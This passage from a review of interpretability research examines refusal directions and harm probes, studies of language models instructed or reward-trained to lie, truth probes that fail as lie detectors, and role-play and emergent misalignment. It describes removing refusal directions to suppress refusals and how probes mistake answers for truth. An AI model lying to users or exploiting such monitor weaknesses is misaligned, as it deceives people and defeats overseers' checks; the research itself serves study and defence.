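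Llama-3.1-8B is the exception. Removing the direction only halved its refusals and made it fail seven of the 36 scenarios it had answered correctly. Random removals of the same size left its accuracy at about 0.747, so damage from the editing doesn't explain the loss. Removing the direction at half strength lowered accuracy by 0.083 while the refusal rate was still 90%. In this model, the direction that researchers would label "refusal" evidently also carries information used for moral judgment.

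The patching experiment suggests why. At layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, patching only moral content gave a transfer of 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgment, while patching only the harm direction gave 0.59. Refusal in Llama seems to depend on broad moral content, so removing the refusal direction also removes some of that content. Refusal is also determined at an earlier layer in Llama than in OLMo-3. Patching out a request's harmful content reduced the refusal reading in Llama at layers 8 to 14 but not at layer 16, whereas in OLMo-3 it still reduced the reading at layer 16.

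Llama and OLMo-3 differ less when measured at the same layer than in the headline results. Reblitz-Richardson chose layer 12 for Llama because it comes before the model commits to refusing, but acknowledges that the exact layer was discretionary. At layer 12 in OLMo-3, the transfers were 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgment, a gap of 0.10, compared with 0.42 at layer 16.

The evidence that the harm direction represents a judgment of harm was also weak in Llama-3.1-8B. In the reply inversion task, steering of matched size along that direction pushed the model's replies towards "safe", so Reblitz-Richardson bases the causal claim on Qwen2.5-14B alone.

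Two further results make it hard to divide the models neatly. The first is from OLMo-3. Instead of editing the weights, Reblitz-Richardson removed directions from the activations at one layer, then ran 100 harmful requests. Removing the refusal direction raised the refusal rate from 62% to 78%, with 33 requests switching to refusal and 17 to compliance. Removing random directions switched none. Editing the weights to remove the same direction had lowered the refusal rate, so the effect of removing it depends on the method.

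In the same experiment, removing the moral-judgment direction made the model refuse 12 requests it had accepted and accept none it had refused. This could mean that moral judgment does influence refusal in OLMo-3, contrary to the main reading of the rank sweep, or that the direction happens to lie close to the mechanism that produces refusal. Reblitz-Richardson does not settle which explanation is right.

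The second result is from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The best single direction switched only 4% of its refusals, and another switched 88% but made the output incoherent. Inserting text into the model's reasoning worked better. Text arguing that a request was harmful made the model refuse all 7 benign requests, and text arguing the opposite made it accept 6 of 10 harmful ones, or 5 of 10 in a repeat test.

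The inserted arguments, at least in the published examples, give both a verdict and an instruction about what the model should do, such as decline. Because of this, and because the samples are tiny, the results are not clear evidence that refusal follows judgment.

In OLMo-3, refusal depends on a narrow harm signal, subject to the statistical doubts above. In Llama-3.1-8B, it depends on something broader. In Qwen2.5-7B, the evidence rules out a purely narrow signal, but the 19 usable pairs were too few to distinguish the remaining alternatives. In GPT-OSS-20B, the refusal direction resembles the harm direction, but no patching experiment has tested whether one depends on the other. The four models also differ in size, training data and method, and nobody yet knows which of these differences matters.

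### Refusals that are not about harm

Models also decline clearly harmless requests, for example by answering that a question is missing information, that they can't open a file, or that they have no body and so no favourite food. If these responses count as refusals, refusal can't always depend on a judgment of harm.

Joad and colleagues collected eleven kinds of refusal of this wider sort, from assistance with crime to incomplete questions, and computed a direction for each in three open models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B the directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, so they were related but distinct. Adding almost any of them made the model refuse nearly everything, harmful or not. The style of refusal varied with the direction, from warnings about safety to remarks about being only a machine.

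Removing the direction for safety refusals largely left other kinds of refusal in place. In Gemma, removing a single category's direction switched at most 14.1% of a mixed set of refusals to compliance, while removing a direction computed from all eleven categories switched 81.1%. In Llama 3, the corresponding figures were 39.1% and 69.5%. Joad and colleagues also broke the activations into separate features and found a small set that recurred across the categories and many others specific to one or a few.

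These findings would make sense if refusal relied on a shared mechanism that could be triggered in several ways, such as by a judgment of harm or by missing information. That would also explain why Arditi and colleagues, who studied only harmful and harmless instructions, found that one direction was enough. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) complicates the single-direction finding even for harmful requests. In every model tested, it identifies regions of up to five dimensions in which any direction controls refusal.

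A smaller study, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026), tested two of these routes by comparing refusals of harmful requests with refusals to answer questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt says. In Gemma-2-9B, switching off features linked to harmful content reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Switching off features linked to questions about the model reduced refusals of those questions from 100% to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. The percentages are rough because each category had only 10 to 20 test prompts, but each intervention had a much larger effect on its own type of refusal.

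They also added the harm direction while the model was declining questions about itself. It still declined, but its use of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random directions, the rate was at most 2.16. When asked to reveal its safety guidelines, the steered model replied that it would not assist in "any illegal or harmful activities". A model's stated reason for refusing is therefore weak evidence of what caused the refusal. It may reflect a changed assessment of the question, or only a change in vocabulary.

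### Harm or the wording of harm?

Every result about a harm direction depends on the assumption that the direction represents harm. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) explain why they don't assume this about the direction they found. They studied models that take spoken requests, and measured refusal by how strongly the model favoured openings such as "I'm sorry" over openings such as "Sure". In Qwen2.5-Omni this margin averaged 6.85 on harmful requests. Removing the direction that separated harmful from benign requests at layer 16 lowered it by 7.10, enough to make the model slightly favour compliance on average.

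But the harmful requests were natural sentences and the benign ones came from templates, so the direction could partly reflect sentence form. When Foo and Lee recomputed it with naturally worded benign requests, the effect shrank to 1.79, about a quarter of its original size. They therefore describe the direction as linked to refusal, not as specific to harm. At layer 8 the contrast was almost perfectly readable (AUROC of at least 0.997), but removing it there lowered the margin by only about 0.10.

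In *False Sense of Security*, the most thorough critique of harm probes, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to separate harmful from ordinary prompts. Accuracy exceeded 98% on data similar to the training data, but on harmful prompts from a benchmark the classifier hadn't seen, it often fell below 40% and in one case to zero. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, without using a language model, scored between 84% and 100% on data similar to the training data.

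They then had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones of the same form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still flagged most of them. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on one benchmark fell from 99.5% to 20.6%, but it recovered to 96.0% when GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests to sound unlike the benchmark. The classifiers had learned how dangerous requests are phrased. They also reacted to single words, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of safe questions such as how to kill (stop) a Python process.

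These results count against the classifiers more than against the claim that models represent harm. In the training data, harm and a certain style of phrasing always occurred together, and a classifier that can use either often uses the easier one. Wang and colleagues also took most of their readings from the last token at the last layer, which is not where Zhao and colleagues found the harm reading. A fairer test of the model would first match the wording of the harmful and harmless prompts.

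In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) used pairs of harmful and benign prompts matched for sentence structure and length. A probe given only surface features had an AUROC of 0.54, close to guessing, while a probe on the activations of Falcon-Mamba-7B reached 0.99, so the model evidently encoded something beyond the form of the sentence. But the activation probe's AUROC fell to 0.78 when they held out the hardest category of XSTest, a benchmark of safe requests that sound dangerous and contrasting unsafe ones.

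Other work also suggests that harm probes track a mix of meaning and vocabulary, in proportions that depend on the prompts used to build them. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that, on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, probes detect harm clearly better than the words alone do. On an independent set, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that a few word-level features from the early layers largely explain how confident a toxicity probe is.

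The harm direction also depends on how researchers extract the activations. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) recovers a harm direction in 12 models, including versions whose refusal direction had been removed, which supports the view that harm information survives without refusal. But two standard extraction methods applied to the same layer, one using the last token and the other taking the maximum over all tokens, gave nearly perpendicular directions. Removing the last-token direction left the other almost untouched.

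This bears on the experiment in which about 60% of refusals remained after the removal of a harm direction. The remaining refusals may depend on harm information that the removal missed, on wording, or on one of the other routes to refusal. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to remove several harm directions at once, on prompts with matched wording, and compare the result with random removals of the same size at the same layer.

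## Does a model told to lie still register the truth?

A harm direction is hard to interpret because people disagree about harm and harmful requests tend to share a vocabulary. Simple facts are less ambiguous. "Paris is in France" is true, and an experimenter can get a model to contradict it by telling it to lie. If a model forms a belief in one stage and reports on it in another, its activations should still distinguish true statements from false ones while it gives wrong answers about them.

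### The search for a truth direction

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a small classifier on a model's activations that could tell true statements from false ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) traces the work that followed. Burns and colleagues found a similar signal without using truth labels, and Marks and Tegmark presented evidence that a single direction separates true from false statements across topics. But Herrmann and Levinstein showed that classifiers trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. In 2024 Bürger and colleagues explained this failure by finding two directions. One separates true from false statements whether they are affirmative or negated, and the other also separates them but reverses for negated statements. A classifier trained only on affirmative statements may use either direction or a mixture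 of the two.

Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" in Llama-3.1-8B was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4, but its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10. In the middle layers it worked on both kinds. The early probe had probably learned whether the city and the country belong together, which for affirmative statements is the same as truth. The researchers also found that asking the model to judge whether a statement is correct changes the truth direction, so an instruction to lie could well change it too.

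### From honest runs to lying runs

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) studied instructed lying in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They used simple true-or-false statements and kept only those that a smaller Llama 2 model answered correctly and confidently, so the larger model was unlikely to get them wrong through ignorance. With the best prompts, the model was right more than 95% of the time when told to be honest and often less than 5% of the time when told to lie. Guessing would give about 50%, so a model that is wrong this consistently must be using the correct answer somewhere in its computation.

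Under many prompts to lie, the model favoured the word "False" whether or not the statement was true, partly because it tended to put filler words before "True". The researchers fixed this by writing the start of its answer, up to the point where the next word had to be "True" or "False". The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions mostly failed to lie when told to.

Campbell and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict whether the statement was true from each attention head's output at the last token of the prompt. They trained the probes on honest runs and tested them on lying runs. In the early and middle layers, a fair number of the probes still reached about 90% accuracy. After about layer 23 of the model's 80, many were wrong on nearly every statement, with accuracy as low as 10%. Probes trained separately on lying runs pointed the same way as those trained on honest runs before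 that layer and the opposite way after it.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then negates that estimate around layers 19 to 23. This resembles the two-step account of refusal, but the negation comes early, so a reporting stage, if one exists here, begins roughly a quarter of the way through the model. Layers before the 40th contribute almost nothing directly to the choice between "True" and "False", and most of the direct contribution comes from layers 45 to 75.

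To find the components responsible, the researchers copied attention-head outputs from honest runs into lying runs. Patching every head in layers 19 to 23, at the last 25 tokens, raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 63%. They then left out one head at a time and found that only 46 heads, or 0.9% of all heads in the model, made any difference. Patching just those 46 worked better than patching all the heads in the five layers:

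| Topic | Correct when told to be honest | Correct when told to lie | Told to lie, 46 heads patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 96.2% | 4.4% | 83.0% |
| Companies | 98.4% | 3.1% | 72.1% |
| Cities | 83.9% | 4.5% | 68.8% |
| Inventions | 81.1% | 19.7% | 40.2% |

The researchers chose the heads using 50 statements about scientific facts, so the other rows show whether the effect carries over to new topics. It mostly does, though on inventions the patched model was still wrong more often than right. Patching also worked in the other direction, as copying heads from lying runs into the honest model lowered its accuracy on scientific facts from 96.2% to 19.5%.

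The patching shows where honest and lying runs diverge, but not that the lying run still contained the truth, because the copied activations came from an honest run on the same statement and may have brought the correct answer with them. The probes are better evidence of that, but they leave open what reverses after layer 23. Campbell and colleagues say it could be a representation of truth, a representation of the model's intent, or the answer tokens themselves.

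### Three prompts and a claim about the factual signal

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, extended the work to newer models. They gave each model a statement and one of three prompts. The truthful prompt described an honest assistant and asked for a correct assessment, the deceptive prompt described a dishonest one and asked for an incorrect assessment, and the neutral prompt just asked for "True" or "False". The models differed widely in how far they went along with the deceptive prompt. On simple affirmative statements, they gave the correct answer this often:

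| Model | Truthful prompt | Deceptive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1% | 10.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.5% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.1% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.1% | 92.2% |

Models told to lie often gave the correct answer anyway. Long and colleagues write that all the models readily follow deceptive instructions, but Mistral-7B barely lied at all. Gemma-2-2B was right 49.4% of the time under the deceptive prompt, which could mean that it lied about half the statements or that it gave the same answer to nearly all of them. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the better liars, still gave the correct answer to 32% of negated statements. When Tiwari and colleagues reused the deceptive prompt on Gemma-2-9B with affirmative and negated statements together, the model was right 40% of the time.

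Long and colleagues analyzed the internal activations of the two models that lied most, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For each prompt and layer, they trained a probe on the activations just before the answer. The probe had to predict the answer the prompt called for, which under the deceptive prompt was "False" for a true statement. On Llama, the best probes reached about 80% accuracy under the deceptive prompt and 84% to 86% under the other two prompts. They conclude from this that the model's factual signal "is preserved", and that deception comes from a late change in which token the model selects.

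A probe that predicts the truth while a model lies doesn't show that the model still registers the truth. Suppose the model lies about all 100 statements in a test, and a probe predicts its answers correctly 95 times. Every answer is the opposite of the truth, so reversing the probe's predictions gives the truth 95% of the time. The accuracy would be the same whether the probe was detecting a preserved belief or only the answer the model was about to give.

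Researchers can test whether a probe follows the truth or the model's answer by training it on honest runs and applying it to lying runs. In honest runs the truth and the answer agree, so the probe could learn to follow either one. In lying runs they disagree on every statement, so a probe that matches the truth on about 95 of 100 statements is following the truth, and one that matches on about 5 is following the answer. Campbell and colleagues ran this test and found that probes followed the truth in earlier layers and the answer in later ones.

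Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each prompt and did not test any probe trained on truthful runs on deceptive ones. They describe their result as a single boundary that predicts the instructed answer under all three prompts, but separately trained probes can't establish that. Even if such a boundary existed, it would track the instructed answer, so it wouldn't be evidence that a model told to lie still registers the truth.

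Long and colleagues show that the deceptive prompt changes the activations substantially. They broke the activations into sparse-autoencoder features and compared the averages under each prompt. The truthful and neutral averages stayed close at every layer, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, but the deceptive average moved away from the truthful one between roughly layers 10 and 16 in Llama. Some of this shift must reflect the prompt's wording, since a prompt about a dishonest assistant will activate features for dishonesty whether or not the model lies. They acknowledge that they ran no causal interventions.

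### What a reversed probe can and cannot show

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a model's later layers can still encode the truth even when a probe trained on honest runs gets nearly everything backwards there. In its experiments, the system prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true value and the required answer are the same on every ally trial, so a probe trained only on those trials could learn either one. They are opposites on every rival trial, so a probe that has learned the required answer will get the true value backwards.

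Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival on every trial tested. At the final layer, a probe trained only on ally trials, where the model was honest, scored an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. Its predictions were almost perfectly inverted because it followed the model's answer rather than the truth. A probe trained on ally and rival trials together, from the same activations, scored 1.000, so the truth was still readable in the final layer.

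Besides seeing both kinds of trial, the second probe had the advantage of training on about twice as many examples and having truth labels for the rival examples. Someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying would not have those labels. A more serious problem for the question of belief is that the prompt states the secret value, so the probe may be reading information the model copied from the prompt.

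Jayabahu also built a version in which the model had to work out the value instead of reading it in the prompt. For example, the prompt gives the lengths of two queues and says that the flag is 1 if the first is shorter. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on both kinds of trial did no better than chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas when the prompt stated the value, it was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was reading the result of a computation. But no model lied reliably in this version. In one repeat on Gemma, the model lied on 54.5% of rival trials and answered 73.3% of ally trials correctly. The strongest evidence that a model registers the truth while lying therefore still comes from the version that states the answer in the prompt.

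A single probe is limited evidence of whether a model told to lie still registers the truth. Jayabahu trained two probes on honest answers from Llama-3.1-8B, one under the same system prompt as the test and one under a different prompt. Both scored perfectly on new honest answers, but on the same set of lying trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. A researcher using only the lower-scoring probe would have concluded that the truth signal had flipped, and one using only the other that it had not. Testing a probe on lying runs shows what that probe follows, but a different probe from the same model may follow something else.

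Jayabahu also added the well-performing truth direction to the reward-trained Gemma's activations, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. Because the steering pushed every trial the same way, this result can't rule out that the model uses the direction, but it doesn't support the idea that the model had a suppressed belief that steering could release.

Another design avoids the problem that a lie is always the exact reverse of the truth. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, the Bob version accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. It would call "12 + 34 = 56" true and "12 + 34 = 46" false, but both versions would call "12 + 34 = 99" false.

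Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's, scoring only the statements where the two disagreed. A score of 1 meant that the probe still tracked the truth, and 0 that it tracked Bob's answers. The probes mostly tracked the truth in the middle layers and became less predictable in later ones. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, or 75% when the test questions were also harder than the training questions. On average, that gap ran from an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.87, so recovering 75% of it gives a score of about 0.79, which is useful but far from perfect.

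These models were trained to reproduce a fixed error rather than told to lie, and the largest had 12 billion parameters. Still, the result agrees with the pattern in Llama 2. In both cases, probes trained on honest runs keep tracking the truth in the middle layers and often stop doing so in later ones.

How well a probe works also depends on the type of lie and the length of the conversation. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth work on the others but do poorly when the model lies to agree with the user, or when the user expects the false answer. The paper includes a dataset built for the second case. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth directions carry over well between short conversations that end in a lie, but poorly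 to longer ones.

### Following the activations through the layers

Researchers can also track how the activations for true and false statements change across layers, rather than probing a single layer. A LessWrong post, *iterative refinement stages of lying in llms*, describes three stages in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Around layer 8, the activations for honest and lying prompts separate. Around layer 13, true and false statements separate under both prompts. From about the same layer, the direction from true to false statements under the lying prompt rotates away from the same direction under the honest prompt, until the two are opposite. *Interpretability of LLM Deception*, the later paper version, covers 20 chat models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

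In *Representations in Motion* (October 2026), a study mainly of Llama-3.1-8B, Yang, Chan and colleagues tested 156 differently worded instructions to lie. For each one, they calculated the direction from false to true statements under the honest prompt and under the lying prompt, and tracked the cosine similarity between the two. The similarity began near 1, passed through 0 and ended close to −1, meaning the direction had nearly reversed. They interpret this as a model retrieving the fact and then transforming its representation of the fact to suit the instruction.

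The same numbers can arise without any transformation of the truth. Suppose the activations contain two signals on separate axes, one for whether the statement is true and one for the answer the model is preparing. The truth signal keeps a strength of 1 throughout, and the answer signal grows:

| Layers | Direction in honest runs (truth, answer) | Direction in lying runs (truth, answer) | Cosine similarity |
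|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Middle | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Late | (1, 5) | (1, −5) | −0.92 |

The overall direction appears to rotate by more than 150 degrees even though the truth signal never changes. A probe trained on honest runs in the late layers would rely mostly on the answer and would label the lying runs backwards, while a probe trained on both kinds of run could find the truth axis. Jayabahu's two probes behaved this way. Cosine similarity can't show whether the model inverts the belief or leaves it in place while a growing answer signal outweighs it.

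In the LessWrong post, a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model never lied when told to, and its honest and lying directions stayed parallel. The post takes this as a sign that the geometry could reveal whether a model is capable of lying. But if the late layers mostly encode the answer, a model that answers the same way under both prompts should have parallel directions, so this result is weaker evidence for that claim.

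Yang and colleagues also found the turn in a task that doesn't involve truth or deception. When the model had to say whether an object was on the left or right from the viewpoint of someone sitting opposite, the left-right direction reversed in the same way. On a scale from 0 to 2, the turn averaged 1.45 for lying and 1.40 for the change of viewpoint. The turn therefore can't be used to identify lying, since any task that requires the model to reverse an answer may produce it.

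Their statistical test gives mixed support to the broader pattern, with strong evidence of a systematic turn for lying and weak evidence for sycophancy. They shuffled the truth labels 10,000 times to see how large a turn would appear by chance. The result for lying was far outside that range (p < 0.0001). For sycophancy, where the prompt told the model to agree with a user's wrong opinion, the average turn of 1.16 was well within it (p = 0.632). Hallucination, the negative control where no turn should occur, had a smaller average of 0.88 but was also outside the chance range (p = 0.0003), so the measure doesn't cleanly separate lying or sycophancy from the control.

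To look for a cause, Yang and colleagues copied the average outputs of attention heads from lying runs into honest ones. Most heads had little effect on their own, but copying a handful in the middle layers together reproduced most of the shift towards the false answer, and the truth direction turned further as that shift grew. The same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect on either. They conclude only that the lie and the turn in the truth direction have some common cause.

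### Separating the instruction, the outcome and the truth

The most useful part of the study deals with single answers. As the results for Mistral and Llama-3.1-70B showed, models often fail to lie when told to, and those failures make it possible to separate the instruction from what the model does with it. Yang and colleagues compared three kinds of run: honest answers, successful lies, and failed lies in which the prompt asked for a falsehood and the model told the truth. They followed each run through the layers along three directions:

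| Direction | Calculated from | Where failed lies fell |
|---|---|---|
| True–false | True statements compared with false ones | With neither of the other groups |
| Honest–lie | Honest answers compared with successful lies | With successful lies |
| Success–failure | Successful lies compared with failed ones | With honest answers |

The honest–lie direction seems to reflect whether the prompt calls for deception, even when the model doesn't go through with it, while the success–failure direction seems to reflect whether it does. All three kinds of run started close together and separated from about layer 9, where the truth directions also began to diverge.

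A lie detector that used only the honest–lie direction would flag a model that was told to lie but told the truth anyway. It would be detecting the instruction, which an operator could often find by reading the prompt.

A simple classifier given the positions along all three directions identified the kind of run 90% of the time, and 77% of the time on lying instructions it hadn't seen. Guessing would be right 33% of the time if the three kinds were equally common. The drop to 77% suggests that some of the original accuracy came from the wording of particular prompts. The evidence on failed lies is also limited, because in the measurements of the turn the failure group contains only 6 of the 156 lying instructions and the success group contains the other 150. Failed lies matched neither group along the true–false direction, so the study separates the instruction from the outcome more clearly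 than it separates either from the truth.

The researchers also tried prompts that never mention lying but give the model a reason to, such as playing a salesperson who needs to close a sale. Some came from the honesty benchmark by Ren and colleagues. The truth direction rotated with these prompts too. A classifier trained on explicit instructions to lie was 68% accurate on them, compared with 82% for one trained on these prompts directly. Some of the activation pattern for instructed lying therefore carries over to lies a model tells to reach a goal, though the roles themselves may account for part of the gap in accuracy.

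## Do truth probes read a belief, and does that belief stay fixed?

A prompt that casts a model as a salesperson gives it a character to play as well as a reason to lie, and playing a character might change which claims the model represents as true. A model told to lie about where Paris is presumably still represents that Paris is in France. But a model told to be Aristotle will say that the Sun circles the Earth, and its activations might also mark that claim as true. A truth probe would then be reading the character's beliefs, and the model would have no settled belief for its statements to contradict.

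### Playing Darwin

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests whether a model's beliefs change when it plays a character, using ten historical figures and five generic types from the same eras. For each character, the paper uses 120 false statements that the person would have believed (for Darwin, that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves) and 120 false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. Because all the statements are false, a truth probe should score both sets similarly unless playing the character has changed what the model represents as true.

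Raw probe scores don't compare well across models, so the researchers rescaled them:

calibrated score = (score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

Calibration rescales probe scores so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. If false statements average −4 and true ones average 6, a statement that scores −3.5 has a calibrated score of 0.05.

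The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B its characters in several ways. The lightest were a system prompt and a series of biographical questions and answers. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers in character. Character training went further. It taught the model to prefer replies that fit a written description of the character over its usual replies, then trained it on self-descriptions in the character's voice. For comparison, the researchers trained models on bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment.

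Besides using the probe, the researchers ran two behavioural tests. In one, they made the model assert the false claim and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked it a question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score for false statements | Stood by the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
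| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Fine-tuning a model to adopt Darwin's persona changed what it said but barely changed the probe's scores. The model identified itself as Darwin 98.4% of the time when asked who it was, but the probe's score for statements Darwin would have believed rose by only a twentieth of the distance from false to true. When challenged, the model usually abandoned these claims, often while still speaking as Darwin, so it hadn't simply dropped the persona.

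The results of character training are harder to interpret. The character-trained model defended its character's errors slightly more often than the misaligned model defended its own falsehoods, but the probe's output shifted less than half as much. The character-trained model also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

These probe figures are less exact than they look. Sturgeon and colleagues give 0.124 both as the rise for character training and as the gap between believed and rejected falsehoods at layer 30, and they put the same gap at 0.201 at layer 56. The layer 56 figure is safer to trust because the probes were trained on plain text, and on statements in chat format they ranked true above false with an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 but did no better than chance between layers 24 and 30. The order of the three interventions is the same with either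 number.

The characters' false beliefs also scored above zero before persona fine-tuning. They scored 0.43 after it, which implies about 0.38 before, while truths from the same era scored 0.86. A discarded scientific theory apparently scores higher than a plain error about a city, perhaps because so many serious books once stated it. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may track how plausible or likely a statement is. The probe's scores did agree weakly with the model's behaviour. The model stood by about 7% of the claims that scored one standard deviation below average and about 27% of those one standard deviation above.

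### Misalignment and the truth signal

The 0.28 figure covers different statements from the other two. The researchers scored the misaligned models on false statements in 13 categories, and scores rose most in two of them: statements that deny historical atrocities and statements that endorse the people who committed them. The 0.28 is the average for those two categories. Neutral and control categories stayed near zero. The behavioural figures in the same row cover all 13 categories. Training on something like bad medical advice thus moved the model's truth scores on a subject far from medicine, even though only 6% of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned.

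The truth direction also changed, with a cosine similarity to the original of about 0.58 in the misaligned Llama, compared with about 0.97 after persona fine-tuning. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes its worldview. The change in direction is weak evidence for this, because character training changed the direction more, to an average cosine of 0.40, but raised the scores of false statements less. The rise in scores is better evidence. It appears with both the original model's probe and one retrained on the misaligned model, and a second dataset, of insecure code, produced the same pattern in a smaller Qwen model.

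A later study, *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026), complicates the idea that misaligned models are the ones whose beliefs have changed. The researchers took 12 facts from Wikipedia's current-events pages that Qwen3.6-27B already represented correctly, and trained a separate copy of the model to assert a false version of each. The falsehoods had no harmful content. The researchers generated the training answers with two kinds of prompt. One told the model to assert the false outcome and never admit it was false, and the other described a world in which the outcome had happened, with its consequences. They deleted the prompts before training, so each copy learned only from questions and answers.

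They then measured how much of the original belief survived:

surviving belief = (average probe score of the true statements − average of the false ones) / spread of scores on unrelated prompts

A score well above zero means the truth still ranks above the implanted falsehood, and a negative score means the reverse. Every copy stated the false fact when asked. Among the copies trained on the instructed answers, those that kept the most belief in the truth gave the most misaligned answers to unrelated questions (the correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another). Training on the coherent story caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts and left most copies with a negative score.

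Sturgeon and colleagues found that misalignment comes with a shift in what the model represents as true, whereas Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that misalignment is worst where that representation has shifted least. Both findings can be right because they concern different statements. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues scored the fact that the training contradicted, and Sturgeon and colleagues scored claims about atrocities that the training never touched. A model might keep believing the contradicted fact but lose some of its beliefs about matters outside the training. Scoring both kinds of statement in one misaligned model would test this.

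The evidence linking surviving belief to misalignment covers only 12 facts, and the two training sets differ in more than how far they persuade the model. Their answers cover the same question templates at similar length, but a classifier that only counts words can tell them apart. That matters because emergent misalignment is sensitive to surface features of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples at first appeared to correct misaligned models almost immediately. Much of that effect came from response length, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

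### Falsehoods the models wrote themselves

In their main measurements, Sturgeon and colleagues put each statement in the user's message. The probe therefore scores how the model represents someone else's claim, which doesn't show whether the model would make that claim itself. They got similar results when they moved the statements into the model's own turn, but the model had not written those statements either.

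*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) aims to close this gap with falsehoods that models produced in character. The researchers put yes-or-no questions to Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models, once with an ordinary assistant prompt and once with a prompt for one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. A Ptolemaic astronomer, for example, had to say whether the Earth travels around the Sun once each year. They kept the 1,486 questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and incorrectly in character. With two replies per question from each model, this gave 8,916 replies.

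Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's default belief much as Ren and colleagues define belief, as the answer the ordinary assistant gives consistently across five samples. A reply that contradicts this answer counts as a lie even if it fits the character the model is playing, though many people would call that acting. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because a user who reads that the Moon landing was a hoax receives the same falsehood whatever produced it.

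They then tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. Most did well on the replies as the models had written them, but this setting is too easy. Every true reply follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a character prompt, so a probe that merely noticed the flat-earther prompt would get a perfect score. The researchers therefore placed both replies after the same character prompt, a test they call the shared-persona prefill. The true reply is now the one that doesn't fit the prompt. Here are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

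| What the probe learned from | Each reply after its own prompt | Both replies after the character prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated under honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Scenes in which a character has a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
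| Elementary facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Elementary facts, some with an order to answer wrongly (the new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe fails when the truth and the prompt conflict, not because the text is unfamiliar. Half of these replies are text the model would not have written after that prompt, but that is also true when both replies follow the ordinary assistant prompt. In that test, Von Klinski and colleagues found that the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991, compared with 0.328 with the original prompt.

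### What the earlier probes followed

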